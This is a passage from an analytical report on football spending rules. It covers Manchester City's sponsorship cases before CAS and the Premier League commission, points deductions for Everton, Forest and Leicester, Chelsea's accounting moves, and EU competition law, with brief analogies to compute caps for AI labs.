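In November 2018, Der Spiegel published internal emails from Manchester City. In one, the club's finance chief wrote that Etihad should directly fund £8 million of its £67.5 million fee, and that ADUG, the owner's company, should fund the other £59.5 million, or 88%. In another, the City director Simon Pearce wrote "we can do what we want", a line that Geoghegan (2026), in *Manchester City*, says sums up the club's attitude to the rules.

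After an investigation, UEFA banned City from European competition for two seasons in February 2020 and fined the club €30 million. It concluded that City had overstated its sponsorship income between 2012 and 2016 and had failed to cooperate. City appealed to CAS, which lifted the ban in July 2020. CAS gave different reasons for the Etihad money and the Etisalat money, and its ruling was not the complete acquittal that many people took it to be.

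CAS held that UEFA had not proved its case on Etihad, because the panel was "not comfortably satisfied" that City had disguised the owner's money as payments from the airline. Comfortable satisfaction is the usual standard of proof in sports discipline, and it is higher than a likelihood but lower than the criminal standard. beIN SPORTS quotes the panel's view that Etihad had paid what it owed and that City had given the agreed services in return. The contracts were worth £220.57 million to the club over the period. A majority of the panel also presumed that Etihad had negotiated a fair price, and did not count the airline as a related party of City, Sheikh Mansour or ADUG. The panel described UEFA's claim that the money had come through unidentified third parties as "based on innuendo", the Canadian radio station CKOM reported.

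Evidence that the owner had funded City's sponsorship would be in the sponsor's accounts or the owner's, not in City's bank records. If the owner gave the airline £59.5 million and the airline paid the club £67.5 million, City's records would show only that the airline had paid in full. The emails were evidence that City's staff had planned for the owner to fund the contract, but CAS wanted evidence that someone had carried out the plan.

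UEFA's investigators concluded that £30 million from the owner's side reached City as Etisalat sponsorship, according to The Independent's *UEFA's Man City probe ruled £30m from owners disguised as sponsor money*. The money went through a broker, according to Planet Sport's *UEFA reveal Manchester City's owners funnelled 30m through broker disguised as sponsorship*. UEFA's rules gave it five years to act, and that limit had passed for these payments, which City received in June 2012 and January 2013. CAS therefore held that UEFA should not have dealt with the Etisalat charges, and did not decide whether the money came from the owner.

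The five-year limit, counted from the payments, expired in June 2017 and January 2018. Der Spiegel published the emails ten months after the second date, so UEFA had lost the right to punish the payments before the public had any evidence of them. A time limit that runs from the breach rather than its discovery favours clubs that hide their breaches well.

CAS cut City's fine from €30 million to €10 million, which the club still had to pay for failing to cooperate with UEFA's investigators, as reported in Inside World Football's *CAS critical of Man City's disrespect of UEFA, but saw no evidence*. Those terms would give a club with something to hide a reason to withhold evidence, since it would risk only €10 million and improve its chances on the main charge, while handing the evidence over would risk a two-year ban and €30 million. A cap can work only if the penalty for withholding evidence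 is at least as severe as the penalty for the breach the evidence would reveal.

### What the Premier League's commission found

The Premier League began its own investigation in December 2018 and charged City in February 2023. The barrister Graeme McPherson, Raj Parker and David Stern heard the case. Their decision, dated 18 September 2026, runs to 958 pages, and the league published it in full on 6 December.

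The league had grouped well over 100 alleged breaches under four charges. Two of the charges had four parts each, making ten in all when the parts are counted separately. The Premier League Disciplinary Commission's *Full decision of independent Commission regarding MCFC dated 2026.09.18* (2026) upheld nine of the ten, all except one of the four parts about cooperation with the investigation.

The core finding is that between 2009/10 and 2017/18 City used "sham" contracts, which misstated what the parties had really agreed. According to the Premier League's summary, these contracts overstated the club's income and understated its costs by more than £900 million in total. With accurate accounts, City would have broken the spending limits of both the league and UEFA by a very substantial amount.

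Most of that sum came through sponsors, and the commission found that the money moved in this way:

1. City signed a contract with a company from Abu Dhabi for a full annual fee.
2. The company and the club understood that the company had to pay only part of the fee itself.
3. ADUG, the owner's company, funded the rest.
4. In at least one contract, the paperwork hid who had paid what.
5. City recorded the whole fee as sponsorship income in the accounts that went to its auditors, the league and UEFA.

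The fourth step concerned Etisalat. Wilson (2026), in *The scale of the offence*, describes an appendix devoted almost entirely to dummy invoices, which the commission said gave "a misleading impression about who had paid what". City's head of finance, Andrew Widdowson, acknowledged the invoices in a report to the chief financial officer. Wilson calls the attempt at concealment clumsy. This matters for anyone designing a cap, because City's staff left written evidence and outsiders still learned of it only through a leak.

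*MCFC v UEFA* also describes an odd feature of Etisalat's earlier contracts. Under an agreement signed in January 2015 that took effect from 1 February 2012, the sponsor paid its fees to ADUG instead of the club. Such a clause can be innocent, because the owner might have advanced the fee to the club and then collected it from the sponsor, which would make the advance a loan. Regulators therefore have to trace the payments to find out who finally bore the cost, and they may not know until years after the season in question.

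*REVEALED* (Harris, 2026) reproduces the commission's table of what the Emirati sponsors and ADUG each paid. ADUG's share over the nine seasons totals £830.7 million, about £92 million a season. Over three seasons that is about £277 million, or more than €300 million at the exchange rates of the time. From 2015, UEFA permitted a deficit of €30 million over three seasons, so the disguised money was about ten times the allowance.

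The remaining £70 million or more came from arrangements that didn't involve the sponsors, and the league describes two of them. In one, ADUG funded other sham agreements that let City record lower operating costs than it really had. If a club owes someone £5 million a year but declares a contract for £2 million, and a company with the owner's money pays the other £3 million, the club's accounts show a cost of £2 million. In the other, City sold its players' image rights, the right to use their names and pictures in advertising, to a company called Fordham. ADUG funded Fordham, so the club recorded the owner's money as income from a sale.

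The commission also named nine members of City's leadership who had "knowledge and approval" of the scheme, according to Daily Maverick's *Commission says Manchester City officials misled inquiry into club finances* (2026). They included chairman Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive Ferran Soriano and Pearce. The commission concluded that Soriano and Pearce had misled it.

Harris argues that the benefit to City went far beyond £830.7 million, and his headline asks whether it was £4.6 billion. He reasons that the hidden money paid for better players, who took City up the table and into the Champions League, which brought in more money for more players. That reasoning is sound, but the figure is much less certain because it depends on how City would have done without the hidden money. With a very rich new owner, City would probably have improved anyway by investing in its stadium and academy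 and finding sponsors who wanted to join a rising team.

### The club's answer

In its *Club Statement* of 6 December 2026, Manchester City denies the whole scheme. It says that the owner did not fund the sponsorships and that the Government of Abu Dhabi, which owned the sponsors, provided part of the money. The club argues that the government has long used sport and culture to attract tourists and investors, and that the league's rules permitted the payments. City adds that the sponsors and the government confirmed this to the commission and supplied documents from the time. Gallagher (2026), in *City appeal puts Abu Dhabi funding defence under scrutiny*, explains that, by the club's account, the money reached the sponsors through the Crown Prince Court, a government office that paid for projects promoting the emirate, and not through ADUG.

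If the club is right about the source of the money, much of the case against it fails. It is not unusual for a parent company to pay for its subsidiary's advertising, and a government that owns an airline can do the same. The defence also has some support from before the dispute. In 2015 the Partnership for Open and Fair Skies, an American airline industry group, published a document claiming that the Abu Dhabi government had covered City's sponsorship in the 2010 season. The document relied on a consultants' report written for the Crown Prince, according to IBTimes UK. The group had a motive to stress the government's role, because it wanted to prove that Gulf airlines depend on state subsidies, but it had no reason to help Manchester City.

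The commission rejected the explanation as something "the club had concocted well after the event" to conceal the scheme. An important witness, the accountant Ahmad Dahabiyeh, said he had overseen the budget through which the Crown Prince Court passed money to state companies. Wilson reports that Dahabiyeh remembered some details almost perfectly but could not give the address of the office where he had worked. The commission concluded that he had made up large parts of this evidence. That finding badly damages the defence, but it doesn't by itself prove that ADUG paid. That claim rests on the club's own emails and reports and on the commission's inferences from them.

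Etihad has also rejected the findings and said it had never taken part in improper commercial arrangements (*Etihad Airways 'categorically rejects' Premier League findings against Manchester City*, The National, 2026). *City fightback gathers pace as Etihad weighs legal action* (Brown, 2026) reports that the airline is taking legal advice about damage to its reputation.

The defence also shows a weakness in the old rules, which could treat two clubs with similar backing very differently because of the legal form in which a ruling family held its assets. Qatar's sponsorship of Paris was openly state money, and UEFA could cut its value because the same state backed the club. By City's account, Abu Dhabi's sponsorship was state money too. But City belonged to a sheikh's investment company rather than the government, and CAS did not count Etihad as a related party. In that case, UEFA could not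 have adjusted the price of the contract.

### What each tribunal could see

CAS and the commission reached different results on overlapping facts, but they worked from very different evidence.

| | CAS, 2020 | Independent commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period in dispute | 2012 to 2016 | 2009/10 to 2017/18 |
| Length of hearing | 3 days | 42 days |
| Main evidence | Leaked emails, contracts, the club's witnesses | Disclosed documents and 30 witnesses, with experts on both sides |
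| Length of decision | 93 pages | 958 pages |
| Etihad sponsorship | Owner's funding not proved | Part of the disguised funding |
| Etisalat sponsorship | Out of time | Part of the disguised funding |
| Cooperation | Club failed to cooperate | Three of four alleged breaches proved |

UEFA went to CAS with a few leaked emails and whatever the club had chosen to give it. The Premier League used formal disclosure, and lawyers searched many millions of documents, most of them on the club's side. The index of documents used at the hearing ran to more than 750 pages, and CAS had no comparable record. The commission could check what City's executives told it under questioning against what they had written at the time, and it decided that some of them had given false evidence.

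The two tribunals applied similar standards of proof. The commission said that such serious allegations needed strong and cogent evidence, but accepted that the league's case depended partly on circumstantial evidence and inference, which is a natural target for the appeal. The time limit made a bigger difference. The Independent pointed out in advance that the Etisalat payments would not be out of time in the league's case, and the commission went back to 2009.

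City's refusal to cooperate also worked against it the second time. *The Manchester City decision shows the costs of an aggressive litigation strategy* (2026), on the lawyer's blog The Empty City, argues that the lack of cooperation and the dishonest evidence put the club at a disadvantage. Once a tribunal stops believing a party's witnesses, it can rely on the documents and draw its own conclusions about the gaps. Obstruction had helped City before a tribunal that had little evidence and had to decide quickly, but it failed before one that could order disclosure and wait.

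### Seven years and nine months

The commission's thoroughness took a great deal of time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | Der Spiegel publishes the leaked emails |
| December 2018 | The Premier League starts its investigation |
| February 2020 | UEFA bans City for two seasons |
| July 2020 | CAS lifts the ban |
| February 2023 | The Premier League charges the club |
| September to December 2024 | The commission hears the case |
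| 18 September 2026 | The commission's decision |
| 29 September 2026 | The league publishes the core of the decision |
| 1 October 2026 | City lodges its appeal |
| 6 December 2026 | The league publishes the decision in full |

The league spent 50 months investigating before it charged the club. Preparing for the hearing took another 19 months, the hearing three, and writing the decision 21. The commission blamed City for part of the delay, saying the club had made "concerted efforts to stop and frustrate" the league's investigation. Those efforts cannot explain the 21 months after the hearing, which the commission called regrettable.

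City has not yet been punished. A three-member appeal board will hear its appeal shortly and should decide in the new year, according to the Premier League's *Independent Commission's full decision on Manchester City* (2026). The commission will decide on a sanction only after that, at a separate hearing, and has no fixed scale to follow. Hill Dickinson's *Manchester City's '115 charges'* (2026), a law firm's guide from before the verdict, lists the possible sanctions as fines, points deductions, repayment of income and, in theory, exclusion from the league. According to the guide, appeals usually concern points of law, fair procedure or the size of the penalty. City is also alleging errors of fact, but the commission's view of the witnesses may be the hardest part of the decision to overturn, because the commission saw them give evidence and the appeal board probably will not.

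The delay weakens any penalty. Sky Sports' *Manchester City charges* notes that City won three league titles in the nine seasons. The club has also had the use of the money since 2009. If a club could have earned 5% a year in the meantime, a fine that arrives sixteen years after the breach costs it less than half of its face value. A points deduction would fall on a team with a new manager and on supporters who had no part in the accounts. The evidence came from a leak, which no league can plan for, and the penalty will come late, so it would have to be enormous to have deterred anyone in 2009.

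For a race among AI labs, the speed of enforcement matters more than the size of the fine. In Gan's model, labs that race get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months. A body working at the Premier League's pace would then need another 32 months to bring charges.

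## Everton, Nottingham Forest and Chelsea: overspending punished and accounting allowed

The Premier League can act much faster when a breach shows up in a club's own accounts. In the 2023/24 season, independent commissions deducted points from Everton twice and from Nottingham Forest once, after both clubs admitted losing more than the rules allowed. Chelsea lost far more from its ordinary business in the same years, but it kept its reported losses under the limit through long player contracts and sales to sister companies, and it lost no points for doing so.

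### The loss limit and the faster timetable

The Premier League's clubs adopted the Profitability and Sustainability Rules in 2013, and the rules applied in full from 2015/16, according to the Premier League Commission's *Decision* (2026) in a case against Leicester City. New rules replaced them at the end of 2025/26. Under the old rules, a club could lose up to £105 million over three seasons, but its owner had to cover any loss above £15 million with money the club would never repay, usually by buying new shares.

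The limit allowed losses of £35 million for each season in the Premier League and £13 million for each season in the Championship, England's second division. A club with one season in the Premier League and two in the Championship could therefore lose £61 million (35 + 13 + 13). The English Football League (EFL), which runs the Championship, has nearly the same loss rules.

The calculation starts from the loss before tax and, like UEFA's break-even test, excludes costs such as youth development and community work. The Premier League also excluded the cost of women's football.

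At first the process was slow. The league charged Everton in March 2023 over a period that had ended the previous June, and the commission ruled that November, during Everton's second season after the breach. The Herald reports that in the summer of 2023 the clubs agreed that a hearing must end within 12 weeks of the charge. Clubs that were losing money also had to file audited accounts by 31 December. The league charged Forest, and Everton for a second time, on 15 January 2024, so both hearings had to end by 8 April, which left time to deduct the points in the same season.

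A 12-week limit is realistic only because the accounts already show the loss and the two sides argue mainly about the penalty. No tribunal could have dealt with Manchester City's sponsorships in 12 weeks.

### Everton's ten points, then six

Everton lost £124.5 million in the period ending in 2021/22, £19.5 million more than the rules allowed. The club admitted the breach but disputed its size. The Premier League announced that, after a five-day hearing, the commission had accepted the league's figure and deducted ten points. The penalty looked severe because a Premier League club loses nine points for becoming insolvent.

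Everton appealed on nine grounds, all about the penalty, and won on two, as the barrister Joseph Bryan explains. The first concerned the commission's finding that Everton was "less than frank" about the funding of its new stadium. The appeal board held that a club can give the league wrong information without being dishonest, and that Everton had not had a fair chance to answer the accusation. The second was that the commission had ignored the most obvious benchmark for the penalty, the EFL's scale for the same kind of breach. The board set the deduction at six points in February 2024.

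The board was strict on almost everything else. A club over the limit should expect to lose points unless it has powerful mitigation, and bad luck that could happen to any Premier League club does not qualify. This rules out the excuse overspending clubs are most likely to use, since nearly every club that misses a budget can point to an injury, a lost sponsor or a poor run of results.

### Nottingham Forest's late sale

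Forest had spent two of the three seasons assessed in the Championship, so its limit was £61 million. It exceeded this by £34.5 million, mostly because it bought many players after promotion in 2022.

Forest's main argument concerned its sale of the forward Brennan Johnson to Tottenham for £47.5 million at the end of the summer 2023 transfer window, after its financial year had ended on 30 June. Johnson had come through Forest's academy, so he had no transfer fee left on the books and nearly all of the price was profit. If Forest had sold him by 30 June, the profit would have more than covered the excess. The club called this "golden mitigation", according to Littleton Chambers, a London barristers' chambers.

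The argument has some force, because the breach came down to about two months. But buyers know about the 30 June deadline, so a club that has to sell by then usually gets a worse price. Forest waited, got a better price and had the use of its squad in the meantime. If panels forgave that, clubs that had sold early to comply would have lost money for nothing. Forest lost four points. The commission did not accept the late sale as mitigation, and an appeal board agreed, the Premier League reported.

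### From pounds to points

According to the lawyers Sananes and Caples, the panels in both Everton cases and in Forest's followed the same steps. They started with a three-point deduction for any breach, increased it according to the size of the excess, and then adjusted it for anything that made the breach more or less serious.

| Case | Limit, £m | Excess, £m | Excess as share of limit | Starting points | Points taken off | Final deduction | Months from end of period to first deduction |
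|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everton, to 2021/22 | 105 | 19.5 | 19% | 6 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| Forest, to 2022/23 | 61 | 34.5 | 57% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Everton, to 2022/23 | 105 | 16.6 | 16% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Leicester, to 2023/24 | 83 | 20.8 | 25% | 7 | 1 | 6 | 19 |

Everton's second case produced a rule of thumb that a club loses one extra point for each 6.67% over the limit. The panel started at a five-point deduction and reduced it to two. It cut two points to avoid punishing Everton twice, because the club had just lost six points for two of the same three seasons. It cut another for Everton's early admission and for the sponsorship income the club lost after Russia invaded Ukraine.

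Forest's penalty was light for the size of its breach. Its panel thought that Everton had lost two points for the size of its first breach, when it had lost three, and gave Forest one more than that, or three. Forest's total deduction therefore started at six points, the same as Everton's, although its excess was three times as large relative to its limit. Under the later rule of thumb, the deduction would have started at about 11 points and ended at nine after mitigation. Forest finished that season six points clear of relegation, so it would still have stayed up by one point.

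Under the EFL's scale, the deduction starts at 12 points and is reduced for smaller breaches, so a club loses three points for an excess under £2 million and all 12 for one over £15 million. The deduction can fall by up to two more points if the club's losses are falling. The EFL wrote the scale in pounds for a limit of £39 million, which is unfair to clubs with a higher limit, and the Premier League Commission converted it into percentages for Leicester. The converted scale and the rule of thumb from Everton's second case both give seven points for an excess of 25%, which is reassuring because different people drew them up.

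The panels have refused to replace points deductions with fines. Leicester itself had argued early in its case that rich owners would "simply pay the fine as a tax", and the commission agreed. A points deduction hurts a rich club as much as a poor one, but UEFA's squad-cost fines have the weakness Leicester described.

Cooperation has earned clubs very little. The panel took two points off Forest's deduction for its early admission and its help with the case, but said a club must go well beyond what the rules already require to earn such a reduction. Leicester asked for one or two points off on the same ground and got none, because it had refused to give the league its annual accounts. But the panel did not add any points for the refusal either. The league appealed on that question and lost, according to its own statement. A club that withholds its accounts can therefore end up with the same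 deduction as one that does only what the rules require.

### What £19.5 million buys

Everton finished 2021/22 four points above Burnley, which was relegated. Burnley claimed compensation, and in June 2026 a commission ordered Everton to pay £35 million, made up of £26 million for lost income and about £9 million in interest. Black Country Radio reported that Everton appealed immediately.

To win its case, Burnley had to show how the overspending had affected Everton's results. Its experts compared clubs' spending on players with their points over 12 seasons, according to the Premier League Independent Disciplinary Commission's *Summary of the Decision* (2026). They estimated that an extra £19.5 million had brought Everton between 3.85 and 7.13 points. They then simulated Everton's season 100,000 times, using team ratings from the gambling industry, and found that without the extra money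 Everton was more likely to be relegated than Burnley. Everton's expert also ran a simulation and got the opposite result.

The commission called this an inexact science, and the case was close. It was not convinced by the estimate of 7.13 points, because players cost less in the early seasons of the data. The lowest estimate, 3.85 points, is smaller than the four-point gap in the table, so subtracting it from Everton's total would have left them just ahead of Burnley. With that estimate, Burnley's case depended on the simulation.

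On the experts' estimates, the deductions should deter small breaches but may not deter large ones. Since 6.67% of the £105 million limit is £7 million, a club loses three points for any breach and one more for each £7 million over. Each £7 million of extra spending wins between 1.4 and 2.6 points. On the lowest estimate, a club that overspends by more than about £55 million gains more points than it loses, even if it is certain to be caught. On the highest, the threshold is about £13 million.

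This arithmetic leaves out a lot. Each extra pound probably improves results less than the last, and a deduction big enough to relegate a club hurts it far more than losing a few places in the table. The gain also comes in one season and the penalty in another, which can make overspending more or less attractive. Still, three points plus one for every £7 million looks too lenient for a very large breach, and the panels have never applied it to one.

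Compensation could fill the gap. Everton would pay £35 million for overspending by £19.5 million, on top of losing six points. But a victim has to prove its loss, which would be very hard for a club that missed seventh place because several rivals overspent. Everton would also be paying after Farhad Moshiri, who owned the club at the time of the breach, has sold it.

### Leicester between two leagues

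Leicester went over the £105 million limit in the period ending in 2022/23 and was never punished for it. It was relegated that season and left the Premier League on 13 June 2023, before its financial year ended on 30 June. Leicester argued that a club breaches the rules only when the year ends, and that by then it belonged to the EFL. It had extended that financial year by a month, as the rules allowed. Otherwise, the year would have ended while Leicester was still a Premier League member.

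The first commission rejected the argument, but an appeal board accepted it. In May 2025 an arbitration tribunal decided that the appeal board's reading of the rules was wrong but not perverse. The tribunal could overturn the decision only if the reading was perverse, so Leicester kept its win (the Premier League published a summary).

When a club moved between the two leagues, any investigation already open passed to its new league. But clubs move in June, months before their accounts are ready, so an investigation into those accounts could not have begun. The rule therefore missed the most likely case, a club that overspends to avoid relegation and goes down anyway.

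The same rule caught Leicester a year later. In the 2023/24 season, when Leicester was in the Championship, it sent the EFL a forecast that prompted an investigation. The case was still open when the club won promotion in June 2024, so it passed to the Premier League, which charged Leicester under the EFL's rules in May 2025, as the club was being relegated again. A Premier League commission recommended a six-point deduction in February 2026, and the EFL applied it immediately. The deduction left Leicester 20th, above the relegation places only on goal difference, according to Reuters' *Soccer-Leicester docked six points for breaching spending rules* (2026). By August the club was up for sale and preparing for the third tier (Roberts, 2026, *EFL heavyweights put up for sale on eve of new season*).

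In its dispute with Burnley, Everton made the same argument as Leicester. It said its breach came too late to have caused Burnley's relegation on 22 May 2022, because its accounting year ended on 30 June. The commission followed the arbitration tribunal and held that a breach belongs to the playing season. That is surely the better reading, since a club's players win matches during the season, before the accounts close.

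### Chelsea's long contracts

A group led by the American investor Todd Boehly and the investment firm Clearlake Capital bought Chelsea in May 2022 and spent more than £1 billion on players in just over two years. A longer contract lowers the yearly amortisation of a transfer fee, so the new owners offered unusually long ones. In August 2023 Chelsea signed the midfielder Moisés Caicedo from Brighton for £100 million, plus possible extras, on an eight-year contract.

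| A fee of £100 million | Five-year contract | Eight-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in each season | £20m | £12.5m |
| Cost over three seasons | £60m | £37.5m |
| Left on the books after three seasons | £40m | £62.5m |
| Result if the club then sells for £50m | £10m profit | £12.5m loss |

Over the three seasons the rules cover, the longer contract lowers the player's cost in Chelsea's accounts by £22.5 million, though Chelsea pays Brighton the same amount either way. That reduction, from a single signing, is larger than Everton's entire first breach.

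The longer contract only delays the cost. On an eight-year contract, £37.5 million of the fee falls in the last three seasons, when a five-year contract would have left nothing to charge. A player who disappoints is also harder to sell, because more of his fee is still on the books and a price that would have been a profit becomes a loss. The club owes him wages for eight years too. A club that keeps buying can delay the full cost for a long time, but its costs rise each year as the old fees accumulate.

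UEFA responded by letting clubs spread a transfer fee over five years at most, however long the contract, for players signed from July 2023. Premier League clubs agreed the same limit that December. Neither change applied to earlier signings, so Caicedo, who joined Chelsea between the two, has for several seasons cost the club £20 million a year in UEFA's calculation and £12.5 million in the Premier League's.

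### The hotels and the women's team

Chelsea's second method was to sell assets within its own corporate group. In 2022/23 the club sold two hotels beside its stadium to a sister company for £76.5 million. In June 2024, two days before its financial year ended, it sold its women's team to its parent company at a profit of almost £200 million.

| Chelsea, £ million | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | Total |
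|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result before tax | −121 | −90 | 128 | −83 |
| From the hotels | 0 | 77 | 0 | 77 |
| From the women's team | 0 | 0 | 199 | 199 |
| Result without the sales | −121 | −167 | −71 | −359 |

With the sales, Chelsea was within the £105 million limit even before deducting its academy and other exempt costs. If those costs were £40 million a season, the loss that counted would have been £239 million without the sales, or £134 million over the limit. Under the rule of thumb from Everton's second case, that would mean a deduction of more than 20 points. Chelsea would surely have sold players to avoid such a penalty, which is what a limit is supposed to make clubs do.

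The Premier League's rules did not exclude profits of this kind. The league could check only that the sister company had paid a fair market value. The women's team may well have been worth £200 million, since in 2025 the American investor Alexis Ohanian paid about £20 million for a minority stake at a price that valued the whole team above that figure. But a fair price does not answer the objection that the same people owned the hotels and the team before and after each sale, and that the money came from within their own group.

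The EFL had already dealt with the problem, after several of its clubs sold their stadiums to their own owners. Since 2021/22 its clubs have not been allowed to count profit from selling buildings and other fixed assets, and in 2023/24 the league extended the rule to anything that takes its value mainly from such an asset. Under that rule, Chelsea could not have counted the profit from its hotel sale, but it might have been able to count the profit from selling its women's team, whose value does not lie in a building.

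In June 2024 the Premier League's clubs voted on a proposal to stop counting such sales, but it fell short of the 14 votes out of 20 it needed. Clubs with something to sell had a reason to vote against it. Everton and Aston Villa sold their women's teams to their parent companies the following year.

### Why UEFA did not count the sales

UEFA's rules leave out profits on sales inside an owner's group. The owner of Northport, the invented club, could give it €20 million or have another of his companies buy its car park for the same amount. Either way, Northport gets the same cash and he still owns the car park. UEFA does not count the gift as income, so it would make little sense to count the sale.

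Chelsea's accounts show a combined profit of £38 million for 2022/23 and 2023/24, the seasons that UEFA examined. Without the sales of the hotels and the women's team, the club would have lost about £238 million. Excluding exempt costs would reduce that loss, but it would still be far above the €60 million that UEFA normally allows.

In July 2025, UEFA gave Chelsea two fines totalling €91 million under its earnings and squad-cost rules, with €31 million due at once. The immediate payment was about a tenth of what the two sales had added to Chelsea's results.

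Chelsea has been punished in England for other conduct. It accepted 74 breaches of the Football Association's rules on agents and outside investors, mostly from 2010 to 2016, under its previous owner. In January 2026 a commission fined it £10 million and added a sporting sanction, and the case then went to the FA Appeal Board (2026). The payments in that case were hidden, unlike the long contracts and the sales, which appeared in the club's published accounts.

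### Why the smaller overspenders paid more

Everton could have avoided its first points deduction with one long player contract or one building to sell. It lost six points because its excess appeared in the one figure the league checked, while Chelsea moved a much larger sum out of that figure. Manchester City has not yet lost a point over a sum more than forty times Everton's excess, and *Manchester City appeal expected in December* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that its appeal is due in mid-December. The clubs that lost points quickly had modest breaches and simple accounts.

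Chelsea's sales did little harm to the aim of keeping clubs solvent, because rich owners put real money into the club and no creditor lost anything. The club can also sell the hotels only once. But the rules also limit how much a club can spend against its rivals, and £276 million from the owners' side gives it the same advantage whether it is recorded as a gift or a sale. The EFL and UEFA had both recognised this, and the Premier League's clubs voted against copying either of them.

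A compute cap that counted only the chips an AI lab owns would have the same loophole. A sister company could buy the chips and rent them to the lab, which would lower the lab's total without shrinking its training runs. The cap would have to count all the compute a lab uses, whoever owns the hardware, and the labs could not be allowed to vote on exceptions.

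## Legal challenges to football's spending rules

A spending cap is an agreement among buyers to pay less, and in football most of the saving comes from paying players less. Hospitals that agreed with each other to limit their spending on nurses would probably be breaking the law, so football clubs need a reason why their agreement is different.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between rivals, and decisions by their associations, that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. Its examples include fixing purchase prices and agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A cap on transfer fees limits investment, and an agreement among AI labs to slow down would limit technical development. Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains nearly the same ban. EU and British law also forbid a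 dominant business from abusing its position, which matters for a league because its clubs have no comparable league to join.

### The test for sports rules

An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove what it did to the market. Price-fixing is the usual example. If an agreement is not of that kind, the challenger has to show that it has a harmful effect, and a sports body can then defend it by pointing to a public interest. The fullest recent statement of this defence is in the European Court of Justice's *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026), a case that football agents brought against the German football association. A rule has to meet four conditions:

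1. It pursues a legitimate aim that is not itself anticompetitive, such as fair competition between teams.
2. It is a suitable way to achieve that aim.
3. No less restrictive measure would achieve the aim as effectively.
4. Its harm to competition is not out of proportion to the aim, and it does not eliminate competition altogether.

The third condition is the hardest for a spending cap to meet. If the aim is to stop clubs from going bankrupt, a league could instead make owners deposit the money for players' contracts in advance, which would protect creditors and leave clubs free to spend. A cap is easier to defend as a way to keep the contest fair, because the problem is then rivals' spending itself. But the league then has to explain why a cap tied to income, which favours rich clubs, is a good way to make the contest fair.

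Parties to a restriction by object cannot use this defence. Their agreement is lawful only if it qualifies for an exemption in Article 101, which requires them to prove that it brings real benefits, that customers get a fair share of them, and that some competition remains. The case can therefore depend on whether a judge classifies a cap as a restriction by object.

### From doping to transfers

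The European Court of Justice first accepted the public-interest defence in 2002, in a case about Dutch lawyers, and extended it to sport in 2006. David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, two long-distance swimmers serving doping bans, argued that the doping rules broke competition law. In its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-519/04 P* (2006), the court held that competition law applied to the rules but that they complied with it. The court also rejected the argument that sporting rules lie outside the law. Today only a few purely sporting rules do, such as the exclusion of foreigners from national teams. Since Meca-Medina, a league has to justify its spending cap, and it can use the public-interest defence to do so.

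The Super League judgment of December 2023 narrowed the public-interest defence. Twelve large clubs had announced a breakaway competition in 2021. UEFA and FIFA, football's world governing body, had rules that let them approve or forbid new competitions, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21* (2023) found those rules contrary to EU law. Sports bodies with such power must use transparent, objective and non-discriminatory procedures, as Sports Litigation Alert's *EU competition law and sports* explains. The court held that the public-interest defence does not cover a restriction by object, so a good aim can no longer justify a spending cap that a judge sees as simple wage-fixing. The judgment also makes it easier for clubs to escape UEFA's spending limits by leaving, because UEFA can now block a rival competition only under clear criteria.

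In October 2024 the court ruled on the FIFA transfer rules that had made it hard for Lassana Diarra, a French midfielder, to join a new club after he left Lokomotiv Moscow in a contract dispute. Under those rules, a player who broke his contract without good cause owed compensation, and his next club was liable for it too, so few clubs would risk signing him. The court held that the rules restricted competition by object, because they worked much like an agreement among clubs not to recruit each other's players. A spending cap also reduces competition for players, but a club under a cap can still bid for anyone within its limit. This is a good reason to judge a cap by its effects, though Diarra's case did not raise the question. A limit on what each player may earn would be more open to legal challenge.

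The court has since shown that even an agreement not to recruit players may be allowed in some contexts. When the pandemic stopped Portuguese football in 2020, clubs in the top two divisions publicly promised not to sign certain players who had ended their contracts. According to Garrigues' *The EU Court of Justice provides landmark guidance on no-poach agreements*, such agreements can in principle be restrictions by object, but their context and aims may lead to a different conclusion. In April 2026, the court left the decision to the Portuguese judges. Batchelor and Frese (2026) write in *A New EU Ruling on No-Poach Agreements in Sports* that keeping squads stable can be a legitimate aim in sport.

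FIFA's limit on agents' fees is the closest of these cases to a spending cap because it restricts a price directly. It limits an agent's pay to a percentage of the transfer fee or of the player's yearly pay. In July 2026, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026) left a German court to decide whether the cap was justified. FIFA welcomed the judgment as support for the key parts of its rules, but that reading is generous because the main question remained undecided. An English tribunal had already found the cap incompatible with British competition law after four agencies challenged it, according to Reuters' *Soccer-FIFA's agent fee cap breaches British competition law* (2023).

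Another FIFA rule let rival agents approach a player who had an exclusive contract with an agent only in the contract's last two months, while the current agent could renegotiate at any time. The court was firmer about this rule, saying it appeared to be unlawful in any event because it gave an undue advantage to agents who already had clients. A cap that eased its limits only for established clubs could face the same objection.

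None of these judgments concerned a limit on clubs' spending. In the closest ruling, in 2016, the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected the Turkish club Galatasaray's argument that UEFA's break-even rule broke EU law.

### Manchester City and the rules on associated parties

The Premier League's clubs adopted their rules on deals with associated parties in December 2021, after a Saudi-led group bought Newcastle United. Until then, the league could adjust a suspicious deal only if the club's audited accounts had identified it as a related-party deal. Under the new rules, a club had to submit an associated-party deal to the league and could not receive any money from it until the league had ruled on the price, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Summary of the Relevant APT Rules*. The league consulted an independent assessor, compared the deal with others in its databank, and normally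 had ten working days to decide.

In February 2024 the clubs made the test stricter. Until then, the league could cut a price only if it was "evidently" more than an unconnected company could have paid. The amended rules dropped "evidently", based the comparison on what such a company *would* have paid in normal market conditions, and made the club prove that the price was fair. They also gave the league 30 days instead of ten, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

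The change from "could" to "would" made the test stricter. In the earlier shirt example, comparable sponsorships sold for between €9 million and €15 million. Under the 2021 wording, a €15 million deal would pass because an unconnected sponsor could have paid that much. Under the 2024 wording, the club would have to show that an unconnected sponsor would have paid that much, and the league might cut the price to €12 million.

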